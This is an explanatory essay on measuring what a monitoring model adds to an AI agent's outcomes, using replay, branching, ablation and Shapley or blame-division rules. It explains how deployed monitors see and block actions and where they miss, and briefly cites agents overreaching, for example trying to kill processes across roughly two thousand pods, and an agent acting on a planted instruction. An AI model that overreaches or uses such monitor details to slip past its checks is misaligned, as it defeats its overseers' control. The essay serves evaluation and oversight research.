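# Replay and ablation for dividing an outcome between a monitoring model and a worker model

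## What is divided, and what a replay changes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, querying databases, sending e-mails or issuing refunds, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies increasingly use a second model to check those actions. In April 2026 OpenAI released such a reviewer for its coding agent Codex, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar check, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August new sessions on most subscription plans would run under it. Both models affect the outcome, good or bad. An operator deciding whether to keep the checking model, buy a cheaper one or upgrade the agent instead has to know what each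 model adds, and the most direct way to find out is to run the work again with one of them changed.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer. A customer complains that parcels came late. The agent must find the current compensation policy (an outdated one is also on file), work out what is due on each order, subtract earlier refunds, pay the customer, e-mail them and declare the job finished. Five kinds of action count as irreversible: refunds, cancellations, e-mails, inventory adjustments and the final declaration. Before each of these, a second model sees the run so far and the pending action, and either lets the action proceed or replaces it with one of its own. A run has 17 such checkpoints on average. At the end, a program compares the shop's state with the correct one, and refunds must match to the cent.

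The worker is the agent that carries out the task, and the monitor is the model that watches it. Papers also call the monitor a critic, supervisor or overseer. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations in one run. The outcome is the score at the end of the run, which here is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

The choice of outcome needs more scrutiny than it usually gets, because one has to be fairly sure that a run succeeded before dividing credit for the success. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, scored the same 306 trajectories of one model twice. A crude text match marked 63.4% correct, while a validator that checked the tool calls, the resulting state and the reported values marked 5.6% correct. Under the validator, a rule-based monitor that withheld suspicious answers did no better than withholding answers at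 random.

Many monitors compute a risk score and act when it passes a flag threshold. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at a predicted failure probability of 0.6. Other monitors return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust, but their instructions can also change how readily they flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with two stages, whose prompts are the same except for the last instruction. In the first stage, that instruction is to lean towards blocking.

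Once a monitor has flagged something, it can respond in several ways:

- It can log the flag and leave the run alone.
- It can warn. In one arm of the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues the action went ahead and the worker received a message that failure looked likely.
- It can block. Claude Code's worker gets the refusal back as a tool result, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. In a variant that Vasudev and colleagues also tried, the system undoes the last action and the worker tries again.
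- It can replace the action, as the refund supervisor does.
- It can hand off. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the worker and turns to the human.

### Why reading the log is not enough

Suppose the worker is about to refund the wrong order. The monitor blocks the payment and gives a reason, and the worker then reopens the policy, pays correctly and passes the final check. The log of this run can't establish whether the monitor caused the success. Without the block, the worker might have noticed the error one step later and made up for it, or it might have reopened the policy for some other reason. The blocked refund never ran, so the log contains no result of it, and every later step comes from a worker that had read the refusal.

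Deployed systems have this gap on a large scale. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer and seven were denied. The worker continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. We don't know what the seven denied actions would have done. Anthropic likewise lists incidents that its monitor prevented, including an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster). The danger is plausible, but it is inferred from the command because nobody saw the consequences.

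Blocking an action for safety can also help the worker complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which fixed rules applied at the point of action raised task success, because they stopped an action that would have silently corrupted the data the rest of the task depended on.

Dividing an outcome is also difficult because part of an action's effect comes through the other party's response to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives a hospital example in which an AI proposes treatments for sepsis and a clinician may override them. A different proposal might lead to a better outcome only because it prompts the clinician to step in, even if the proposed treatment is no better. Similarly, a glaring mistake at the refund desk may lead to a better outcome than a subtle one because the glaring mistake gets corrected.

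Careful readers, human or model, have so far done poorly at identifying the responsible step from the log alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that absorbs a planted instruction and issues a refund. The step that calls the refund tool only carries out a decision made one step earlier, though it looks like the cause. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best accuracy Shah cites for naming the responsible step is about 14%. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, still prefer a model that reads the log and reasons about what a corrected step would have led to, without executing anything. They object that altering one step in a replay changes later prompts and tool results, so conclusions can shift from one rerun to the next. This is a fair objection, but it seems to be more a reason to run many continuations and report the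 spread, as Shah does, than a reason to avoid replay.

### The run as a causal model

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each quantity, that give its value from earlier quantities and a chance term. A monitored run needs only a few, which repeat at every step:

1. The worker proposes an action: *a* = W(history, chance).
2. The monitor returns a verdict: *v* = M(the visible part of the history, *a*, chance).
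3. The environment executes *a*, a substitute or nothing, according to *v*, and returns an observation: *o* = E(state, executed action, chance).
4. The history grows by the action, the observation and whatever the worker gets to see of the verdict.

After the last step a checker computes the outcome from the final state.

In Claude Code, "the visible part" consists of the user's messages and the worker's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the worker's own prose and the tool results before the monitor sees the transcript. M therefore lacks those inputs in the model, and the worker's explanations cannot influence the verdict.

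*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines an intervention in this framework as a change to one equation that leaves the others as they are. Shah implements five such changes for a single agent: redraw an action, force an action, replace an observation, edit the history, or swap the model from some step onward. Most of what a monitor does during a run fits this list. A replacement forces an action, a refusal replaces the observation the tool would have returned, and a warning edits the history.

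For dividing the outcome, the useful changes are those to the mechanisms themselves.

Removing the monitor means setting M to "always allow". Running a system with a component removed, or with a stand-in for it, is called ablation. The monitor's measured effect always depends on what it is compared with. Without its reviewer, Codex could let all 720 of those actions through or interrupt the user 720 times, since both modes exist. Anthropic similarly describes its own monitor, which missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions, as a large improvement on having no checks and arguably a step back from careful human approval. An experimenter can also unintentionally change W along with M by deleting a passage about the monitor from the worker's instructions.

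Swapping the monitor replaces M with another function. Documentation for OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewing agent replaces the user at the approval step, while the worker's folder and network access stay the same. This is close to a textbook intervention, although OpenAI made it for convenience.

Moving the flag threshold keeps the risk score and changes only the cut-off. Swapping the worker replaces W. Removing the worker would leave no actions to score, so calculations that require its absence substitute a reference worker, which might be an older or weaker model.

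### Re-scoring, rerunning and branching

"Replay" covers procedures of very different strength. Log re-scoring computes what a new monitor or threshold would have flagged in recorded runs, without rerunning them. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer in roughly this way on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. The method takes little compute and doesn't affect live systems, but it is accurate only up to the first step where the new verdict would have changed what happened. After that step, the log records a run that would have gone differently under the new monitor. This problem does not arise for a monitor that only logs.

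A full rerun starts the task from the beginning. Vasudev and colleagues ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic and compared the success rates. The comparison includes all the later consequences of an intervention, but also considerable noise, because the worker makes every choice again from the first step. Two runs of the same task can end differently even when nothing has changed, so this design needs many tasks or many repetitions.

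The third procedure is to branch from a restored state. Canale and Soulis rebuild the shop as it stood before a chosen step by executing the recorded actions again, and they check that every observation matches the original byte for byte. From that point they run five continuations in which the same worker carries on after the monitor's replacement action, and five placebo continuations in which it carries on after its own original action. Any success in the placebo continuations cannot be due to the monitor. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) does the same with simulated robot arms, saving the complete state of the simulator and robot controller every eight or ten steps and restoring it later.

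The branches share a past, so any difference between them comes from what happens after the split or from sampling noise. Replay requires an environment that can be restored. Shah reasonably leaves real tools with side effects out of scope, since restoring the worker's context does not reverse a payment that has already gone through.

### Average effect, effect at a state, effect in one run

People who ask what the monitor contributed may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

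They may mean the monitor's average effect over many tasks, called the removal effect. This is the success rate with the monitor minus the success rate without it, for the same worker and tasks. Full reruns give an estimate of it. It is the figure that matters for deciding whether to deploy the monitor, and it equals the share of runs the monitor saves minus the share it spoils.

Or they may mean its effect at one particular state, say when the worker has read the old policy and is about to pay. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes the intervention advantage as

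A(i, h) = E[U | do(i), h] − E[U | continue, h],

where h is the history so far, i the intervention and U the value of the result. In words: average the results of intervening here, average the results of letting the worker go on from here, and subtract. Repeated branches from the same state estimate both averages.

The risk of failure is different from the benefit of intervening. A worker that opens the wrong file may be as likely to fail as one that pays the wrong customer, but it can easily go back. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) found that among states with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was the best choice in 46% and giving up in 48%, with the two kinds mixed together along the scale. Adjusting the scores to match observed failure rates cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the losses from bad decisions.

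The advantage also depends on which interventions are available, so an alarm worth acting on in one system can be useless in another. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked at 66 failed robot runs. By a cautious estimate, 14 of them contained a point from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success. When a scripted recovery manoeuvre was also available, the count rose to 34.

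Finally, they may be asking whether this particular run, the refund that went out on Tuesday, would have failed without the monitor. Branching gives the odds of failure from the branch point, but each branch draws new chance terms, while the question is about the ones that occurred. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that different causal models can fit all the observed behaviour equally well and still give different answers to this counterfactual question, so answering it requires assumptions beyond the data.

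### A numerical example

The figures below are invented, and later calculations reuse them. The example has 100 refund tasks, one monitor and two workers, one a current model and the other an older one. We assume the counts have no sampling error.

| Worker | Successes without the monitor | Successes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 70 |
| Older | 30 | 50 |

For the current worker, the removal effect is 10 points. One can trace that figure to individual states in a simple case where the monitor may step in at most once per run and the worker sees no trace of its approvals. Until the monitor steps in, runs with and without it follow the same probabilities, so the whole removal effect must come from the runs in which it acts. The effect equals the share of those runs multiplied by the average intervention advantage at the states where the monitor acted. If it stepped in on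 40 of the 100 tasks, that average would be 25 points. Stepping in could easily have done harm at some of those states, and one cannot tell from the average which runs succeeded because of the monitor.

The older worker gains 20 points from the same monitor, twice as much as the current worker. The columns show that replacing the older worker with the current one adds 30 successes without the monitor and 20 with it. Each model's contribution therefore depends on what is already in place, so a Shapley share averages that contribution over the orders in which the two could have been added.

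## Dividing a joint result with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for players who earn something together and have to split it. The rule needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the players. Here the players are components of a system, and v(S) is the success rate when the components in S are in place and stand-ins replace the rest. In a system of n components, component i receives

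φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves i out. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, meaning the change in the result when i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A worker W and a monitor M can join in only two orders, so both weights are ½:

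φ(M) = ½ [v(M) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(W,M) − v(W)]

φ(W) = ½ [v(W) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(W,M) − v(M)]

When the worker is absent, a reference worker takes its place, so v(∅) is the reference worker's success rate on its own, and v(M) is its success rate under the monitor.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two-player form with an escape room. One agent gives up 1 to pull a lever, which lets the other through a door worth 10. Neither earns anything alone and together they earn 9, so each is due 4.5, and the agent at the door should transfer 5.5 to the other. As printed, the formula that the paper's agents apply after a task mistakenly uses an agent's contribution to the full team for every subset. Since the weights add up to 1, the formula gives each agent its removal effect of 9, and the two agents would claim 18 in total.

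If the older worker is the reference in the refund example, the four cells are v(∅) = 30, v(M) = 50, v(W) = 60 and v(W,M) = 70. The monitor adds 20 points with the older worker and 10 with the current one, so its share is the average, 15 points. The current worker adds 30 points without the monitor and 20 with it, so its share is 25.

The shares sum to 40, which is v(W,M) − v(∅). This property, called efficiency, always holds because v(W) and v(M) cancel when one adds the two formulas. The shares divide only the 40 points by which the pair improves on the older worker alone, not the other 30 successes. Removal effects lack this property. Removing the monitor lowers the result by 10 points and going back to the older worker lowers it by 20, which accounts for only 30 of the 40.

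The missing 10 points are the interaction:

I = v(W,M) − v(W) − v(M) + v(∅) = 70 − 60 − 50 + 30 = −10.

If the two improvements added up, the pair would reach 80. It reaches 70 because the better worker avoids some of the errors that the monitor would have caught. The Shapley rule splits this 10-point shortfall, the interaction, evenly, so the monitor's share is the 20 points it adds with the older worker minus 5, or 15. A report should give the interaction alongside the shares, because someone who reads only "monitor: 15" may expect to lose 15 points by switching the monitor off, when the loss would be 10.

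Splitting the interaction evenly follows from four axioms that only the Shapley rule satisfies together (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019, *Asymmetric Shapley values*). Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total being divided. Nullity gives zero to a component that never changes the result, and symmetry gives equal shares to components that make the same contribution to every subset. Linearity means that if the score is a weighted sum, each component's share is the sum of its shares of the parts, with the same weights. An operator who values each success at some amount and subtracts computing costs can therefore divide successes and costs separately and combine the results.

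The example treats the counts as exact. If each cell came from 100 independent runs, the standard error would be about 4.8 points for the monitor's share, 6.7 for its removal effect and 9.5 for the interaction. An experiment of that size could not distinguish an interaction of −10 from zero. Running all four versions on the same tasks usually reduces these errors, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

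### What stands in for the worker

If the reference is instead a worker that does nothing, it completes no refunds and the monitor has no actions to correct, so the cells are 0, 0, 60 and 70. The deployed system is the same as before, but the monitor's share falls to 5 and the worker's rises to 65. The interaction changes from −10 to +10, and the two components now look like complements, because the monitor adds nothing when paired with a worker that does nothing.

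The monitor's share is half its removal effect plus half of what it adds to the reference worker. The first term is 5 points for any reference worker, but the second depends on which model is used as the reference worker, and that can be a model nobody intends to deploy.

| Reference worker | v(∅) | v(M) | Monitor's share | Worker's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 50 | 15 | 25 | −10 |
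| No action | 0 | 0 | 5 | 65 | +10 |
| Random actions | 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0 |

The last row shows another hypothetical case, where the monitor can replace actions and saves ten tasks that a worker acting at random would have failed. The monitor then gets credit for its skill at doing the worker's job.

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain predictions have the same problem with absent inputs. A model that predicts income from age and education can't run without a value for age, so they have to supply one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists all zeros, the average over the data and random draws among the values used, and warns that the choice heavily influences the result while the criteria for choosing can be unclear. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. In *The Many Shapley Values for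 Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this freedom of choice makes the uniqueness result meaningless. The axioms pick out one rule once v is fixed, but different ways of constructing v give very different answers, and some credit inputs that the model never uses.

That criticism also applies to the worker and monitor, but the problem is somewhat smaller because a company could actually run an older model, whereas a person of no particular age has no natural meaning.

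Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, measured how much agents' Shapley shares depend on what stands in for an absent agent. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on two cooperative games, one in which predators chase a prey and one in which harvesters pick apples without killing the trees. An absent agent either stood still, took random actions, or copied the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. In the apple game, the shares under standing still differed from those under copied actions by 73.1 reward units on average, while the shares under random and copied actions differed by 20.5. These gaps are large, since the whole team earned about 450. The ranking of the agents stayed coherent within each method.

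Heuillet and colleagues prefer to have an excluded agent stand still, because a randomly moving one does harm by running into walls or stripping trees bare. That harm affected most of the combinations they sampled and lowered the shares overall. They also checked one result directly by removing a sixth harvester whose share was near zero, and the team's reward stayed at about 450.

Their reasoning applies only partly here. When a harvester is idle, the others can keep playing and pick the apples it leaves, but when the worker is idle, nobody else can pay the refund. "No action" also needs a precise definition. In the back office of Canale and Soulis, declaring the job finished is itself a checkpoint, so a worker that does this immediately gives the monitor a chance to substitute a first action, and v(M) might then be above zero.

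*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for teams of language models. To simulate a team without a given agent, it replays the log up to that agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages with fixed random seeds, while the absent agent outputs nothing or a frozen reference model replaces it. Replaying the log saves computation when the monitor is absent, because the log is usable up to the monitor's first verdict, but saves almost none when the worker is absent, because the worker moves first.

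The proposal by Yang and colleagues is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its shares add up to the system's full score, which is correct only if a team made up only of stand-ins scores zero. With the older worker as reference, the shares should add up to 40, not 70. The proposal also divides credit only in successful runs and handles failures separately, by locating the first error. It allows negative shares, but runs that the monitor spoiled count as failures and are left out, so averaging over successes alone would overstate the monitor's contribution.

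An operator choosing between an upgrade and a monitor should probably use the older model as the reference, since the operator could go back to it. Doing nothing is a sensible reference for other purposes, such as dividing the full value of an automated service among its suppliers. Random actions are unlikely to be the relevant alternative for any decision about refunds.

### Whether the order should count

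The Shapley rule gives equal weight to the order in which the monitor comes first and the order in which the worker does. But a monitor acts on what the worker has already done, so one could argue that the monitor-first order never occurs.

Frye and colleagues drop the symmetry axiom for cases like this. Their asymmetric Shapley values allow any weights on the orderings, provided the weights add up to 1, and still satisfy efficiency, linearity and nullity. Putting all the weight on orderings in which causes precede their effects favours root causes, while using the reverse orderings favours immediate causes. In their model of census incomes, a person's sex had a fairly small share under symmetric Shapley values but the largest share under asymmetric ones, because it also influences marital status, occupation and hours worked, which the symmetric version credits separately.

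For the refund example, the possible weightings give these shares, with the monitor's first:

| Reference worker | Equal weights | Worker first | Monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 15 and 25 | 10 and 30 | 20 and 20 |
| No action | 5 and 65 | 10 and 60 | 0 and 70 |

Adding the worker first gives the monitor a share equal to its removal effect, so the choice of stand-in affects only the worker's share. This is a considerable practical advantage because that choice is the most arbitrary one.

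Whether causality requires putting the worker first is less clear. Within a run, the worker's actions influence the monitor's verdicts, and those verdicts influence the worker's next actions. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) compares several causal structures. When two factors influence each other in a cycle, the asymmetric rule treats them equally and gives the same result as the symmetric rule. Moreover, the experimenter swaps whole models, and the choice of worker doesn't cause the choice of monitor, even though the worker's actions cause the monitor's verdicts. A better argument for putting the worker first is that it is already in place and the operator is deciding whether to add a monitor. Someone who already runs a monitor and is considering a new worker should use the opposite order.

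Heskes and colleagues also show a drawback of giving up symmetry. Their example is a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Each input is useless without the other, and when the function returns 1, the symmetric rule gives them ¼ each. If the first input is declared to precede the second, even with a causal link of zero strength, the asymmetric rule gives the first 0 and the second ½. Similarly, if a worker and a monitor could succeed only as a pair, putting the worker first would credit the monitor with the whole success.

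Their proposal keeps both orderings and changes v. They compute v(S) by intervening to set the inputs in S to their values and letting the effects on other inputs follow. Methods that only observe which values tend to occur together cannot separate a cause from a correlate. Intervening also lets them split each share into a direct effect and an indirect one that passes through other inputs. For example, the season may affect bicycle rentals only through the temperature. The symmetric causal rule then divides this indirect effect evenly between season and temperature, while the asymmetric one gives it all to season.

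Analysts who work from a table of past data need extra knowledge to do any of this. Users of the software package *shapr* (2025) must specify at least a partial causal ordering and, for the causal version, whether hidden common causes affect each group of inputs. A replay experiment makes most of this knowledge unnecessary, because rerunning the task with another monitor is itself the intervention, and the result includes its later effects on the worker.

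### Rules for dividing blame

So far the baseline has been a system with something missing. Another approach is to divide the shortfall from the best the system could have done. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) does this for several agents that act over many steps towards a common reward. Let Δ be the reward if all the agents behaved optimally, minus the actual reward. For a subset S of the agents, Δ(S) is how much the reward would rise if the agents in S behaved optimally while the others behaved as before. A blame rule turns these numbers into a score for each agent.

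Suppose the current pair completes 70 refund tasks and a perfect pair would complete all 100, so Δ = 30. The best possible worker under the current monitor would bring the total to 90, so Δ(W) = 20. The best possible monitor over the current worker would bring it to 85, so Δ(M) = 15. The paper compares five rules. For two agents, the Banzhaf index, which weights all subsets equally, is identical to the Shapley value.

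| Rule | Worker | Monitor | Total | Main strength and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 20 | 15 | 35 | Rewards improvement; may assign more blame than there is |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf index | 17.5 | 12.5 | 30 | Shapley assigns the exact shortfall; neither always rewards improvement |
| Max-efficient rationality | 15 to 20 | 10 to 15 | 30 | Never blames a group for more than it could fix; several answers, often little blame |
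| Average participation | 11.7 | 10 | 21.7 | Never over-blames in total; leaves part of the shortfall unassigned |

The marginal contribution rule assigns each agent blame equal to Δ(i). Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have corrected. Average participation, which the paper introduces, takes every non-empty subset, splits its potential improvement equally among the members that matter to the outcome, and averages over the subsets.

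The most important property for a monitor is what the paper calls performance monotonicity: if an agent changes its behaviour so that the team does at least as well, and the others stay the same, its blame must not rise. The Shapley value violates this, which sounds odd until one writes out the monitor's blame:

½ Δ(M) + ½ [Δ − Δ(W)].

The second bracket equals the result of the perfect pair minus the result of this monitor with its ideal worker, so it depends on how well the monitor would suit a worker that doesn't exist. Suppose the operator makes the monitor stricter. This suits the clumsy real worker, and the pair's result rises from 70 to 72. But the strictness would obstruct an ideal worker, whose result under this monitor falls from 90 to 84. Δ(M) is then 13 and the second bracket is 16, so the monitor's Shapley blame rises from 12.5 to 14.5 although the system has improved. Under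 marginal contribution, its blame falls from 15 to 13.

Triantafyllou and colleagues observed this in a simulation that closely resembles monitoring. One agent steers a figure across a grid with dangerous squares, and a second can override it for a penalty. The second agent plans with a model of the first agent's behaviour, which may be right or wrong. Ideally, the second agent's blame would be lowest when that model is right, because it then acts optimally for the partner it has. Marginal contribution and average participation gave that result, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

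The paper also proves that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that make no difference. If the figures will guide the tuning of a monitor, I expect giving up efficiency to do the least harm, because a rule without performance monotonicity can penalize useful adjustments and push the tuning in the wrong direction.

A second simulation shows what can go wrong when a method gives up efficiency. Four agents move through a graph, and the team is rewarded at each step only if at least m of them choose the lower level, which none of them does. With m = 1, any agent could fix the problem alone, and the blame assigned by marginal contribution added up to more than the total shortfall. With m = 2, no agent could fix it alone, so under the same rule no agent received any blame. The Shapley value distributed exactly the full shortfall every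 time. A worker and a monitor could be in the second situation if, for example, the worker ignores warnings and the monitor gives useless ones, because improving either alone would then achieve nothing.

When the experimenters computed Shapley blame from an estimate of the agents' behaviour, they typically blamed an agent too much, and the less they knew about the behaviour, the larger the excess. Assigning the lowest blame consistent with the plausible behaviours avoided this, but left more of the shortfall unassigned to any agent.

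All of these figures require knowing the optimal behaviour, which one can compute for a small grid but not for a coding agent. A stronger model could replace the ideal worker, but the figures would then measure blame relative to that model, so they would again depend on the choice of reference.

### Estimating the shares by replay

*Causal Agent Replay*, Shah's tool for rerunning a failed agent from a chosen step, uses Shapley values to divide a failure among the steps. Its most basic intervention redraws one action from the same model in the same situation, which measures how much the result depended on that particular draw. For each step, the tool keeps the earlier actions as recorded, redraws the step, runs the agent forward several times and compares the failure rate with the recorded failure. It reports confidence intervals for the rate and for the difference.

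Redrawing a step and running forward from it also redraws every later step, which confounds the estimate of that step's effect. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to issue a wrongful refund, and then issues it. Redrawing the harmless lookup also gives the agent another chance at the decision, so many of the new runs end well and the lookup appears to matter. Shah addresses this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, because redrawing later steps no longer saves the run.

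This rule finds only one step, so it fails when two are jointly responsible. If a failure requires two errors, correcting either one prevents it. Each step therefore looks fully responsible when the other error is held in place, and the two effects add up to about 2. If the other step is redrawn instead, each can look irrelevant. The Shapley calculation averages each step's effect over these situations, where v(S) is the failure rate when the steps in subset S are held at their recorded actions and the remaining steps are redrawn.

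The number of subsets doubles with each added step, so Shah samples random orderings of the steps and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. He estimates v(S) anew for each ordering. Reusing the first estimate would save model calls, but it would make the marginal contributions look more consistent than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. He also avoids the common shortcut of stopping an ordering early, since it may skip a decisive late step.

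Shah tested the estimator on two synthetic models whose causal structure he knew. In the first, the middle of three steps alone determined the outcome, and the single-step method correctly identified it. In the second, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the third, and they summed to 0.909, close to the theoretical value of 1 − q² = 0.91.

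The agreement between 0.909 and 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks. Within each ordering, the contributions cancel down to the difference between the first and last values, so the sum tests only those endpoints. The split between the two steps is a stronger test. If q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, q must be 0.3 and the correct share for each step is 0.455, which is close to both estimates. Under the same assumption, redrawing the first step has an effect of 0.91 and redrawing the second has an effect of 0.7. These add up to 1.61, which is the over-counting that Shah reports for the single-step method. The rule of the latest step would have assigned all the blame to the second step.

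Shah validated the tool only on synthetic models, so its accuracy on real agents remains unknown. A real agent may take dozens of steps, and holding a late step at its recorded action makes little sense if redrawing the earlier steps has changed the situation. For example, a recorded "refund order 12" does not fit a run in which the agent has moved on to order 15. Hosted models also do not replay exactly, so the tool reports how often the actions match.

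The same estimator can credit components if the players are the worker and the monitor instead of the steps, but the reference has to change. Shah's stand-in for a step is another draw from the same model. If we kept that stand-in and grouped all the worker's steps into one player and all the verdicts into another, the total to divide would be the recorded result minus the average result of the same two models. The shares would then measure how much each model contributed to this run going better or worse than usual, so an excellent monitor that behaves identically every time would get zero.

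To measure what the models contribute, one needs Shah's other intervention, which swaps the model from a given step onward:

1. Choose a reference worker, and let "always allow" stand in for the monitor.
2. Run each task from the start in all four combinations, several times each.
3. Average the results in each cell, compute the two shares and the interaction, and resample the tasks to obtain confidence intervals.

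With two components, four cells cover every combination, so there is no need to sample orderings. Sampling becomes useful with more players, such as a planner, a second monitor or a set of tools. Heuillet and colleagues needed about ten hours on a desktop processor to estimate shares for five agents from 1,000 samples each, even though their agents were small networks in a simple game. Their sampled shares differed from the exact ones by 5 to 8% on average, except for an agent whose share was close to zero, where the relative error reached 53%. A monitor that rarely intervenes may well have a share near zero too, so its error is better expressed in points than as a percentage of its share.

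### Shares from a single recorded run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to obtain Shapley values without rerunning anything. They start with the items a grader uses to score the final answer, such as "mentions the bleeding risk". A language model traces each item back through the log to the messages that support it and records which agents wrote or transformed them. This gives the smallest groups of agents sufficient to produce each item.

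From there the calculation is exact. One of their examples has five agents. Agent B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E uses B's original to write the scored sentence. Judging by the log, two groups seem sufficient, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The second contains the first, so the method drops it, and B and E each get half the credit. If either of two agents could have supplied an item alone, the value is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where x is 1 for an agent that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The last term is a negative interaction like the −10 above, and splitting it evenly gives each agent ½. Removing one agent at a time would give both zero, since the other would still supply the item.

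Jiang and colleagues prove that their value equals the classical Shapley value when the set of participating agents alone determines whether an item gets produced, the log records everything relevant, and no agent's contribution depends on order or is masked by what another agent does.

They tested the claim on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked on separate parts of each question so that the conditions would hold. Their method needed 13.7 model calls per case, against 95.9 for running every subset. Its ranking of the agents correlated at 0.814 with the exact ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.575 for removing one agent at a time and 0.479 for asking a model to judge the whole log. The weak result for removal suggests that the agents' contributions overlapped to some degree, because removal effects would equal Shapley values if the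 contributions were additive. Grading noise may also have weakened that result, although the main analysis left out items on which the grader contradicted itself.

To test the tracing, the researchers took 160 of the links the model had identified, deleted each supposed source from the context, and let the agent write its message again. The supported content appeared in 96% of the unchanged replays and in 2% of those without the source. Rewording the context while keeping its meaning did not have this effect. 149 of the links met the researchers' criteria for confirmation, but the tests don't measure how many real links the model missed. Using a different model for the tracing noticeably changed the size of the shares, but the rankings stayed similar, with correlations above 0.81.

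A monitor breaks the theorem's conditions almost by definition. Its verdict depends on order because it needs an action to judge, and blocking an action is a form of masking. An approval adds no content to the final answer, so a monitor that correctly approves every action leaves nothing to trace. When a monitor stops a wrong refund, the log contains the refusal and perhaps the reason. If the worker uses that reason, the method can give the monitor credit. But if the main benefit is that a customer was not paid twice, no scored sentence can be traced to the monitor, and its share could be near zero. Jiang and colleagues found a related gap in their tests of more complex teams, where some agents contributed little content but could still make the whole system fail when corrupted.

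Their method may therefore suit a monitor that works as a critic, writing suggestions that the worker incorporates. The value of a monitor that mostly prevents actions depends on what would have happened without it, so the cells of the Shapley table have to come from actual runs.

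## Whole runs with and without the monitor

The simplest way to measure what a monitor adds is to run every task once with it and once without it, keeping the worker, tools, step limit and final check the same. The removal effect is the difference between the two success rates. Comparing the two runs of each task also shows how many results changed in each direction. The removal effect alone doesn't show this, because it is zero both for a monitor that never acts and for one that saves ten runs and ruins ten others.

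### Recoveries and disruptions

In the refund example, the current worker completes 60 tasks without the monitor and 70 with it. Suppose the pairs look like this:

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without the monitor | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Succeeds without the monitor | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 16 tasks that fail without the monitor and succeed with it are recoveries, and the 6 that succeed without it and fail with it are disruptions. The success rates alone do not determine these counts, because 10 recoveries and no disruptions would also give 60 and 70, as would 30 recoveries and 20 disruptions.

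Vasudev and colleagues summarize such a table with three rates. The failure rate p is the share of tasks that fail without the monitor. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of the original successes that become failures. Recoveries therefore make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d, so

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

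In the example, p = 0.4, r = 16/40 = 0.4 and d = 6/60 = 0.1, so the change is 0.16 − 0.06, or 10 points. The monitor breaks even when p·r = (1 − p)·d, or p = d/(r + d), which here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The worker fails on 40% of the tasks, well above the break-even rate, so the monitor helps.

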